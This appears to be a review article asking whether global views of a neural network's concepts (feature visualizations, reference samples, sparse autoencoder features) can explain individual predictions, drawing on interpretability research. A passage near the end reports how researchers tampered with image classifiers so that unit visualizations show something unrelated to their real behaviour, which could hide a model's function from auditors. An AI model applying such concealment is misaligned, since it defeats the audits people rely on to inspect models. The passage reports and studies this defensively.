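# Are global views of a neural network's concepts enough to explain its individual predictions?

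## What neuron-level and sample-level explanations show

Some interpretability research describes what the parts of a neural network respond to across many inputs. Other work explains a single output, such as why a classifier labelled one photograph "Labrador retriever". A good enough catalogue of what a network has learned might seem to make these individual explanations unnecessary. That would save a lot of work, because a network in use makes far more predictions than anyone could examine one at a time.

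### Units and activations

GoogLeNet, for example, is an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. It takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Between the input and output are hidden layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the layer before. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a hidden layer as a cube. Two of its axes represent positions in the image, and the third represents channels, each of which applies one detector at every position. Each cell of the cube is a neuron, and the number in it is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to the image.

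A unit is any part of the network that people treat as carrying one meaning, such as a neuron, a whole channel, or a direction that combines many neurons. Its concept is the human-understandable pattern that people take it to represent. In GoogLeNet's early layers these patterns are mostly edges, while later layers have units for shapes and parts of objects, including floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. These names are approximate. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear units, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them, but the name "floppy ear" leaves out these differences.

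### Pictures of what a unit responds to

A global concept view shows what units respond to in general, rather than for any one prediction. It usually consists of pictures that researchers synthesise or select from real data.

The synthetic kind is a feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed. Without further constraints, the resulting image is full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't occur in ordinary photographs. Researchers therefore penalise noise, or they jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps, or they restrict the search to images that a second model rates as natural. The last option gives the most realistic pictures,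 but it can be unclear which details came from the classifier and which from the second model.

Reference samples are real images that illustrate a unit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to choose them, which is to run a dataset through the network, score each image by the unit's activation, and keep the few with the highest scores. When the unit is a channel, its activations at all positions have to be combined into one score. Adding them up favours images that contain the pattern in several places. Taking the maximum favours images with one strong instance, which may be so small that a viewer has trouble finding it.

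If every photograph in a dataset that strongly activates a unit contains a building against the sky, we cannot tell from the photographs alone which of the two matters. An optimised image can help because it tends to contain only what drives the activation. But optimisation normally produces one extreme example, while a dataset also contains images that activate the unit moderately or weakly.

### Accounts of one prediction

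A sample-level explanation, or local explanation, describes what the model used to make one particular prediction. The most common form is the attribution map, a heatmap that shows which parts of the input contributed to that prediction.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced an early sample-level explanation, the saliency map, and derived it from a linear classifier. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, S(I) = wᵀI + b, then the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The saliency map shows the magnitude of this derivative at every pixel, taking the largest of the three colour values. Computing it takes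 one backward pass through the network. The brighter a pixel is in the map, the more a small change to it would change the score.

The same reasoning applies to hidden units, and much of the later evidence depends on the distinction between a unit's activation and its relevance. Relevance is a score for how much a unit, or a part of the input, contributed to one chosen output. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, it is the unit's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. For example, if a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 2 and each further point of activation adds 3 to the Labrador score, its relevance is 6. If a grass unit has an activation of 10 but adds only 0.1 per point, its relevance is 1, so it ranks below the floppy-ear unit despite being more active. Relevance can also be negative, when a unit's response counts against the class,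 and it depends on the chosen output, because evidence for a Labrador may be evidence against a tabby cat.

Achtibat and colleagues apply this to the choice of reference samples. They rank images by the unit's relevance rather than its activation, so the selected images are ones where the unit mattered to a prediction. One unit can then have different sets of reference samples for different classes.

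Relevance is an estimate, however, and attribution methods compute it in different ways. In 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues saw no clearly right method and suspected that all the existing ones were somewhat wrong. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, still warn that explanations computed after training may not reflect a model's actual reasoning. Explanations that do reflect it are called faithful. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, describe a popular test of faithfulness, which sets the features that an explanation ranks highest to a neutral baseline value, one after another, and measures how the model's confidence changes. If the confidence barely changes, the explanation probably ranked the wrong features highest.

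### What each view leaves out

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but not what the network recognised there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of three portraits that a network sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 and over. The heatmaps highlight the eye region in all three. When the researchers broke the predictions down by unit, they attributed the first to large irides and round eyes, the second to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows, and the third largely to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. These differences are not visible in the heatmaps because each pixel's value combines the contributions of every unit that used that pixel, and the total cannot be separated afterwards.

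A global concept view has the opposite gap. A picture of GoogLeNet's floppy-ear unit shows that the network can respond to floppy ears, but not whether it did so for a particular photograph, where the dog's ears may be outside the frame. Even if the unit did respond, the response may have had little effect on the output, or may have been evidence for a different breed. The 2017 visualizations did not show how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice, as the researchers acknowledged in the post announcing their next article, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

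They combined the two. For one image, they computed how much each channel contributed to the output and showed the top channels by their feature visualizations, so a reader sees "floppy ear" alongside its contribution. Achtibat and colleagues' Concept Relevance Propagation goes further by drawing a separate heatmap for each unit. In both cases, the global pictures show what each unit represents, but finding out which units mattered still requires running the network on that one image.

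### Units with more than one meaning

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns instead of the single concept assumed so far. *Feature Visualization* includes an example from GoogLeNet, channel 55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, foxes and car bodies. Polysemantic units weaken both kinds of explanation, because even a correct relevance score for channel 55 would not show whether the network had detected a cat or a car.

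Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units of meaning, and they considered directions instead, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Random directions often looked interpretable to them too, though less often than single neurons, and they said they had almost no idea how to select the meaningful ones. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a later attempt to do this. An SAE is an auxiliary network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features out of a very large set, and to rebuild the original activations from them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will stand for one thing, but someone still has to work out what that is, generally from the inputs that activate it most. Activation also still differs from relevance, because an SAE feature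 can be active without much effect on the output.

### How the two views came apart

The technique behind feature visualization, activation maximisation, dates from 2009, when Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent searched for inputs that maximise the activity of a chosen neuron. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier. They looked for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the class score and the second term keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. The result is a picture of how the network represents a class in general. In the same paper they presented the saliency map, which is computed for a single image, and noted that the class picture is instead "not specific to any particular image".

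Later work summarised more of the network at once. The Activation Atlas of 2019 collected activations for millions of images, arranged them on a two-dimensional map and visualised the local averages. A system called Summit drew graphs of how features interact across layers for a whole class. Achtibat and colleagues point out that such graphs do not explain individual samples. They argued in 2022 that local and global methods each give partial insight and leave the user to bridge the gap. A year later, Dreyer and colleagues restated the argument for high-risk uses such as medicine, where the single decision often matters most. Global methods are therefore not sufficient on their own, while local methods depend on slow and possibly biased human interpretation. The two papers share several authors, who were presenting methods that combine the two views and so had reason to stress the weakness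 of each alone. The core of their argument is still sound, whatever the merits of their methods, because a heatmap with one value per pixel cannot show which units were involved, and a picture made without reference to an input cannot show what happened on that input.

Researchers define "local" and "global" explanations differently. In their survey, Wan and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one sample, whether the whole image, a patch of it or the internal features computed from it. They call explanations of the entire model global, and include explanations of individual neurons in this group. Explanations of a category or a concept shared by a group of samples are "semi-local". Dreyer and colleagues, by contrast, call class-wise explanations global. A summary of how a network recognises flamingos is therefore semi-local under the first definition and global under the second,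 so the claim that "global explanations suffice" means little unless "global" is defined.

### Three ways the replacement could fail

Whether a particular prediction can be explained from a global view alone is partly a question of principle. A list of everything a network can recognise, together with the input, might be enough to determine what the network used. Alternatively, interactions between the units might carry information that the list lacks, in which case sharper pictures of the units will not help.

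A single image of a unit may also be an unreliable guide to that unit. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of channel 143 in the layer mixed4a. Its optimised image shows a pair of eyes and downward curves, so a reader would reasonably take the channel for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had curves that pointed upward. The channel turned out to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Nobody would have predicted from the first image that the channel would also respond to a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

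Explanations of individual predictions can also take a long time to read. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that it would take hours to understand the long tail of channels that slightly affect the output for a single image, and Dreyer and colleagues note that a concept-based explanation may involve hundreds of concepts. If many predictions rest on much the same combination of concepts, a reader could study one typical pattern, called a prototype, instead of every prediction in the group. How much time this saves depends on how similar the predictions in the group are, and on whether the reader can still spot those made for unusual reasons.

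## What theory says about explaining a prediction from a global view

Suppose that a classifier computes its score for "scarlet ibis", a red wading bird, from the activations of three units:

score = 2 × feather + 3 × red + 1 × water

Two images can get the same score for different reasons. Image 1 has feathers and red but no water, while image 2 has feathers and a lot of water but no red.

| | Activations (feather, red, water) | Contributions | Score |
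|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | 5 |
| Image 2 | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 3) | 5 |
| Average | (1, 0.5, 1.5) | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 5 |

By average contribution, red and water each matter a little, which is true of neither image. The weights in the formula rank red first, although image 2 contains no red. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the red unit's activations were ten times as large and its weight were reduced to 0.3, every score would stay the same, but red would rank last.

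Even so, a global view is nearly enough for this classifier. The score is a weighted sum, so multiplying each weight by its activation gives the exact contribution, without an attribution method. A reader who has the three weights only needs the three activations for each new image. Many image classifiers end in a layer of this kind, called a linear head, though it usually has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

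### When concepts interact

If we replace 3 × red with 3 × min(red, feather), red counts only to the extent that there are feathers. Both images still score 5. A photograph of a red car, with activations (0, 4, 0), scores 12 under the old formula and 0 under the new one. Raising red from 1 to 2 adds 3 points if feather is 2 and nothing if feather is 1, so red no longer has a single weight that holds for every image.

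The concepts also no longer have exact contributions. Removing red from image 1 lowers its score by 3, and removing feather lowers it by 5, because the red term then falls to zero as well. These losses add up to 8, more than the whole score, because each includes the 3 points that require red and feather together. An attribution method could credit those points to red, to feather or to both, and the formula doesn't determine which is right.

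A complete global description would still explain the prediction, because anyone who knows the new formula and the three activations can calculate the score and see which terms produced it. A list that gives each concept a single importance score would not be enough. In a real network, the complete formula is the network itself, which has millions of weights, too many for anyone to read.

Some global scores summarise how a concept affects many individual images. Kim and colleagues introduced one of these, TCAV, in 2018, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets out its formula. TCAV uses a linear classifier to detect a concept in a layer's activations, and takes the classifier's coefficients as the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which a small step in this direction would raise the class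 score.

In the first ibis formula, all three concepts have a TCAV score of 1 because adding a little of any of them raises every image's ibis score. TCAV therefore doesn't distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 1. In the second formula, adding red raises the ibis score only in images where feather exceeds red, so red's TCAV score is the share of such images. Image 2 counts toward that share even though it has no red. TCAV measures the effect of adding more of a concept, which can differ from the effect of the amount already in the image, and calculating it still takes a separate derivative for each image.

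### Dividing a contribution into a global and a local factor

The ibis classifier has one unit for each concept, which real networks generally don't. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, assume instead that a network represents each concept as a direction in a layer, and they learn two directions per concept. A patch's representation moves in the encoding direction when the patch contains more of the concept. The decoding direction is for measuring how much of the concept the patch contains.

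A concept's encoding and decoding directions can differ because the representation of a patch also contains other information, which the decoding direction has to cancel out. Suppose a concept has the encoding direction (1, 0) and unrelated information has the direction (1, 1). A patch with an amount α of the concept and β of the unrelated information has the representation (α + β, β). Its first coordinate mixes the two amounts, but its dot product with the decoding direction (1, −1) is (α + β) − β = α.

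With both directions, the contribution of concept i in patch p to the score of class c is a product:

contribution = (w_c · s_i) × (v_p,i − v⁰_p,i)

Here w_c is the network's weight vector for the class and s_i is the concept's encoding direction. Their product is a global coefficient, the same for every image, that gives the concept's effect on the class. The second factor, which depends on the sample, is the amount of the concept in the patch minus the amount in a baseline. The baseline is an artificial representation from the region where the network is most uncertain about the class. The product of the two factors explains the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's.

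The contributions depend on the baseline. If the ibis classifier's baseline has activations of 0.5 for all three concepts, the baseline scores 3, which leaves 2 points to explain in each image. The contributions become (1, 1.5, −0.5) for image 1 and (1, −1.5, 2.5) for image 2. The lack of red in image 2 now counts against the ibis, whereas before it contributed 0.

In the ibis example, these products add up exactly to the difference in scores. In a trained network, Doumanoglou and colleagues need four terms to account for that difference. Two are the concept contributions from the sample and from the baseline, which together give the products above. The third corrects for imperfectly learned directions, and the fourth is a residual that the concepts don't explain.

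This derivation applies to networks that average the last layer's patches and then apply a linear head. Averaging is linear, so the class score splits into a sum over patches and concepts. The local factor still contains all the interactions between concepts in earlier layers, but doesn't show them separately. The coefficient for red can show how much red counts towards the ibis class, but not why the network detected red in a particular patch.

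A reader also can't work out the local factor by looking at the photograph. For ResNet18, an image classifier trained on photographs of places, Doumanoglou and colleagues learned 512 pairs of directions in the last convolutional layer. In a test collection, 86% of the patches triggered at least one of the concept detectors. The researchers matched 407 detectors to a human-labelled concept, using a lenient threshold of 4% overlap between the detected and labelled areas. On average, about 81% of the patches that a detector marked contained its concept, but it marked only about 20% of the patches that contained it. Seeing sky in a photograph is therefore weak evidence that the network's "sky" detector responded to it. The researchers tested five convolutional networks and no vision transformers, and they never looked for more concepts than the layer has dimensions. Their method also requires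 that concepts are directions.

### What a unit's extremes reveal about the rest of its behaviour

So far the global information has included the network's weights. A feature visualization contains much less, just an input that gives a unit a very high activation and sometimes another that gives it a very low one. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what anyone could conclude from these two inputs about the unit's activation on a third.

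The theory treats a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes a perfect visualization, which finds the inputs with the lowest and highest activations and reports both activations. A decoder is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses this information to predict f for every other input. The theory measures the decoder's error at the input where that error is largest.

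A decoder that always predicts the value halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder and every unit f, there is a unit f′ with the same visualization for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This remains true if the reader knows that f is a neural network, that training has minimised its expected loss on some data distribution, that it is piecewise linear, or that it only rises or only falls.

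The proof compares two functions that agree at their extremes and differ in between. Each gives the activation of a unit with a single input between 0 and 1, and the activation is 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. The first function stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. Both have the same visualization, so a decoder has to make the same prediction for both. But at input 0.5 one activation is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function has a flat stretch, so one of its extremes is not a single point, but a slight slope would fix that and barely narrow the gap. Both functions consist of linear pieces, so an ordinary neural network can compute them exactly.

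The same pair of functions shows that no decoder can guarantee even a correct judgment, from the visualization, of whether an activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. At 0.5, one function is closer to its maximum and the other is closer to its minimum.

Stronger assumptions about f help only to a limited extent. If f is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, the theorem's guaranteed error falls from a half to a quarter of the range. A known limit on how steeply f can rise helps only if the limit is low. In the example above, a maximum slope of 1 leaves only the straight line from 0 to 1, but a maximum slope of 2 already allows both functions in the proof.

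A picture of a unit's extremes doesn't always reveal its weights, even when the unit is a weighted sum of only two inputs. Suppose one unit's activation equals red and another's equals 1 − water, with both inputs between 0 and 1. An image with red and no water gives both units their highest activation, and an image with water and no red gives both their lowest. For an image with both red and water, the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. The ibis classifier is also linear, but it was easy to explain because the reader had its weights.

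The theorem allows that a global view may be enough when a network's structure is known. Constant functions and linear functions of one input can be recovered completely from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a regularisation term to the search could also make linear units with many inputs recoverable. For example, the objective that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013 subtracts λ‖I‖² from the class score. If the score is linear, with weights w, the best image is w / 2λ, which is the weights rescaled. Because known structure can make units recoverable, Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with more linear or otherwise constrained units. The theorem also does not limit methods that read the network's weights or run the network on the sample in question.

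It is also a worst-case result, which proves that a misleading f′ exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave the probability of this as an open problem and address actual networks in separate experiments. People can still predict some units' activations from visualizations better than chance if their way of reading the pictures happens to suit those units, but they can't know in advance which units these are. Reference samples have the same weakness in principle, because two functions can have the same ten most activating images and differ on every other image.

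### The smallest sets of concepts that settle a prediction

Interactions can make exact contributions ambiguous, but someone who wants to know why the classifier chose "ibis" may only need to know which concepts would have produced the same answer on their own, or which ones would have changed the answer if removed. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation based on these ideas.

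An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the prediction. If the network keeps these concepts, erasing any combination of the others leaves the prediction unchanged. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. "Minimal" means that every concept in the set is needed, so one image can have several explanations of each kind, and they can differ in size.

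Suppose the original ibis classifier, without the minimum, outputs "ibis" whenever the score is at least 2. Feather contributes 2 points to image 1 and red contributes 3, so either alone is enough, and the abductive explanations are {feather} and {red}. Changing the output requires erasing both, so the only contrastive explanation is {feather, red}. For image 2, the abductive explanations are {feather} and {water}, and the contrastive explanation is {feather, water}. For any prediction, every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one, and one of the researchers' search algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds together.

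Checking the full definition of an abductive explanation means testing every combination of the remaining concepts. With 300 concepts in the vocabulary, there are far too many combinations to try. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that if the network still makes its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change that prediction. Under this assumption, known as monotonicity, they can erase all the remaining concepts at once and run the last part of the network only once.

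The assumption fails if a concept can lower the class's score. For example, a fourth concept, "indoors", might contribute −1 to an image in which feather contributes 2 and red contributes 3. Feather alone reaches the threshold of 2, so {feather} passes the quick check. But restoring only "indoors" lowers the score to 1, and the classifier no longer predicts "ibis", so {feather} does not guarantee the prediction.

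Canizales and colleagues tested how often this happens by taking their most widely applicable explanations and restoring up to ten random concepts one at a time. Across eight groups of images, the abductive explanations kept the prediction in 53% to 99% of the checks. They conclude that the guarantee holds probabilistically for the great majority of combinations, though the lowest figure supports this only weakly. For contrastive explanations, they prove that the quick check is enough without monotonicity, but the proof requires a set to be minimal among all its subsets. Two of their three algorithms shrink sets by dropping one concept at a time, which can miss a smaller set if monotonicity fails.

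Bjøru and colleagues use the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a concept would have produced a given answer, in cases where the concept is absent and the classifier does not give that answer. They use it to explain both single predictions and a model as a whole, and the ibis formula with the minimum shows how the two can differ. Two images with activations (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0) both score 1, below the threshold. Adding one point of red changes nothing in the first image, which has no feathers, but raises the second image's score to 2.5, above the threshold. The probability that red is sufficient is therefore one half over the two images, but 0 for the first image alone and 1 for the second.

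The framework also includes a causal model of the concepts, so changing one concept can change others that depend on it. Erasing a concept inside the network is meant to leave the other concepts unchanged, but in practice it doesn't always do so. The two approaches can give different answers about the same concept, so the choice between them depends on whether the reader wants to know the effect of changing the scene or of changing the network's representation of it.

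### From one image to a group

Canizales and colleagues focus on what they call behaviours, groups of images that a model treats alike, such as all the deer it classifies correctly or all the trucks it mistakes for something else. They compute the explanations of each image and count how many images each explanation applies to. They record whether a concept is positively or negatively present, so {forest, positive} and {forest, negative} are separate explanations. For the two ibis images, the count is two for {feather} and one each for {red} and {water}. {feather} is true of both images, unlike the average contributions at the start.

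They applied this to three kinds of image classifier, ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP, using a dataset of animals and objects and one of satellite photographs. They obtained the concepts by passing short captions through CLIP, which is trained to match images with text. For ResNet18 and VGG19, they translated each image's representation into CLIP's, erased concepts there, and translated the result back. For some correctly classified images of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was sufficient. For others, the prediction changed when they erased both the positive presence of "bay" and the negative presence of "countryside".

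One image could have hundreds or even thousands of explanations, but a few explanations applied to many images. In each of the four groups the researchers studied most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one of three methods of erasing concepts. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones. The researchers also split groups in half at random and found that the most frequent explanations in the two halves usually overlapped. When they mixed images from several groups, each explanation applied to a much smaller share of the images, which suggests that the explanations were specific to the original groups.

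This is some evidence that a short list can describe many predictions, but the list is less complete than the coverage figures suggest, because an image counts as covered if any one of its explanations is on the list. {feather} covers both ibis images, but a reader who saw only that explanation wouldn't learn that red was also sufficient in one and water in the other. The method also requires sample-level work. The researchers had to test the explanations on each image before counting them, so the list reduces the amount people have to read but not the amount of computation.

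The names of the concepts are a separate source of error. For satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, the five most widely applicable explanations included {fairy} and {coal}. Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant concepts. VGG19 had more of these cases than the other classifiers, which they suggest may be due to imperfect translation between its representations and CLIP's. The erasure test shows that the direction labelled "fairy" was enough to preserve the prediction when the other concepts in the vocabulary were removed, but not that the direction is related to fairies.

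## Experiments on how a single visualization misleads

The name "fairy" came from captions, but researchers name most units by looking at a few inputs that strongly activate the unit and describing what they have in common, so the name depends on which inputs they look at.

### Top examples from different datasets

BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns text into vectors. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took one vector of 768 numbers for each sentence from BERT's final layer and treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. They then looked up the sentences that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, three datasets gave three clear but unrelated patterns:

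| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and report what happened on it |
| Online novels | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would reasonably have called neuron 221 a detector of song titles.

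To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences in four datasets. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted anything the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all the neurons), or ten sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

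| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences for a neuron usually had a pattern, but so did those for a random direction. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses that particular neuron to represent it. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would have one. This average comes from a small sample of only five to eight neuron sets per dataset. The annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction.

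The effect comes from the geometry of BERT's vector space, where the four datasets occupy different regions and similar sentences sit close together within each region. If the datasets were towns and a neuron's activation were distance north, the ten northernmost houses in one town might all be brick because the same builder built the whole street, while those in the next town might all be wooden. Neither fact would mean that brick or wooden houses generally become more common further north.

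Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the dataset. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010), on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that the patterns come mainly from local clusters of similar sentences. Because both overlaps are so low, the result is better evidence that clusters contribute to the patterns than that they are the main cause.

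A few unusual sentences also recur across neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten Quora questions for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places. But the effect persisted without the most distant 1%, and even without the most distant 10%.

Some neurons are related to particular words across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into fifths, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of combinations, compared with almost none by chance. A list of the ten sentences that activate a neuron most can easily miss these trends, because the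 trends span the whole range of activations and the top sentences may share other properties unrelated to the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. This can expose a wrong label, but a label that passes may still be wrong, since the next dataset may produce another pattern. The patterns found for neuron 221 (song titles, dates and objects in pockets) also don't combine into a single meaning. Ranking reference samples by relevance instead of activation would change which examples a reader sees, but they would still come from a particular dataset.

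### Several descriptions for one unit

A unit that responds to several patterns needs more than one description. According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. That is too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives every unit five descriptions. The researchers collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and group them by meaning into five clusters. A language model then summarises the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster. The researchers applied this method to a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning. The new descriptions included numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

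To test a description, the researchers generated texts that fit it and compared the neuron's activations on these texts with its activations on control texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a control text does, so chance is 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while the average over all five was 0.65. When the researchers gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five scored 0.65 on average and the average over all five was 0.52. The best of five wrong descriptions is often a lucky match, so the fair baseline for the 0.85 is 0.65 rather than 0.5.

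The best description is clearly informative, but the other four average only about 0.6, and some of them may describe patterns that the neuron barely responds to. The number of descriptions is fixed at five, so a unit with a single meaning gets five similar descriptions, and a unit with eight meanings can't get one for each. The excerpts include only strong activations, and they all come from one collection of web text, which leaves the dataset problem unsolved.

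*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a protocol that also covers weaker activations. A language model describes each feature from up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. A second language model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in new texts. Some of these texts are deliberately difficult because the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. A description that is slightly too broad may pass a test with random inactive texts but fail on these.

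Examples that activate a feature, however weakly, don't show where it fails to respond. If all of a feature's examples are harmful requests, a reader may assume that it responds to harmful requests in general, although it might respond only to some. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts that resembled a feature's examples, and measured how many activated the feature. They tested 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

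The language model might have written poor imitations, so the researchers also ran a blinded check with human annotators. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. One known cause of such failures is that a more specific feature activates instead. For instance, a "math" feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active.

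The 82 features are about 6% of the highly interpretable ones, which suggests that most clear labels are reliable. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the features they sampled from this SAE, because those features were too rare or often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The share in the whole SAE could be quite different. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, so adding features to get more specific concepts may make them less reliable on average.

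### Synthetic images and normal behaviour

Feature visualization doesn't require choosing a dataset, because the optimisation can search all possible images. However, it may produce an image unlike anything the network normally processes, and a unit's response to such an image may reveal little about its response to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues, whose theorem limits what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes, also studied this problem in image classifiers.

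They began by deliberately altering networks. They added a small classifier to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) to distinguish photographs from the images that arise during optimisation. This is easy because those images clearly differ from photographs at every stage, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. It controls a new unit, which copies an existing feather unit when the input is a photograph and an existing doughnut unit when the input is synthetic. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, even though the unit responds only to feathers in photographs.

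Repeating this throughout the last layer let the researchers exchange the units' visualizations or replace them with a chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Exchanging all the layer's visualizations lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues also manipulated visualizations without using a classifier. They added components to a ResNet-50 that are inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and active above them. This works because synthetic images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

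These networks show that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to its normal behaviour, but not that this happens without tampering. A company could in principle use such a trick to hide something from an auditor. The researchers think this is rarely plausible, but still advise against relying on feature visualizations to audit a model that someone else trained.

They also checked an unaltered Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer because each is known to give the score for one class. If the visualization of the "cat" unit shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. To test this, they ranked the units in each layer from most to least active for each image and measured the correlation between the rankings for two images. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs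 of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a cat visualization had about as much in common with a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

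That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, so similarity there can be low because a visualization has unnatural colours and textures, even if it shows the right ears and whiskers. This explains low similarity less well in the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* had described units for parts of objects. The check also covered only one network and one visualization method. It tested only last-layer units, but people mostly need visualizations for hidden units, whose meaning they don't already know.

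Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, including real images. They warn that even this combination may be unreliable, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate real examples too. They also offer their similarity check as a way to flag suspect new visualization methods, though a method that passes could still mislead.

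### Images for one class at a time

Standard feature visualizations can also be hard to interpret because one image mixes several of the patterns that activate a neuron. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) instead makes a separate image for each class. It optimises each image to activate the neuron, raise the class's score, and match the class's name according to CLIP. It then masks the parts of the image that barely activate the neuron.

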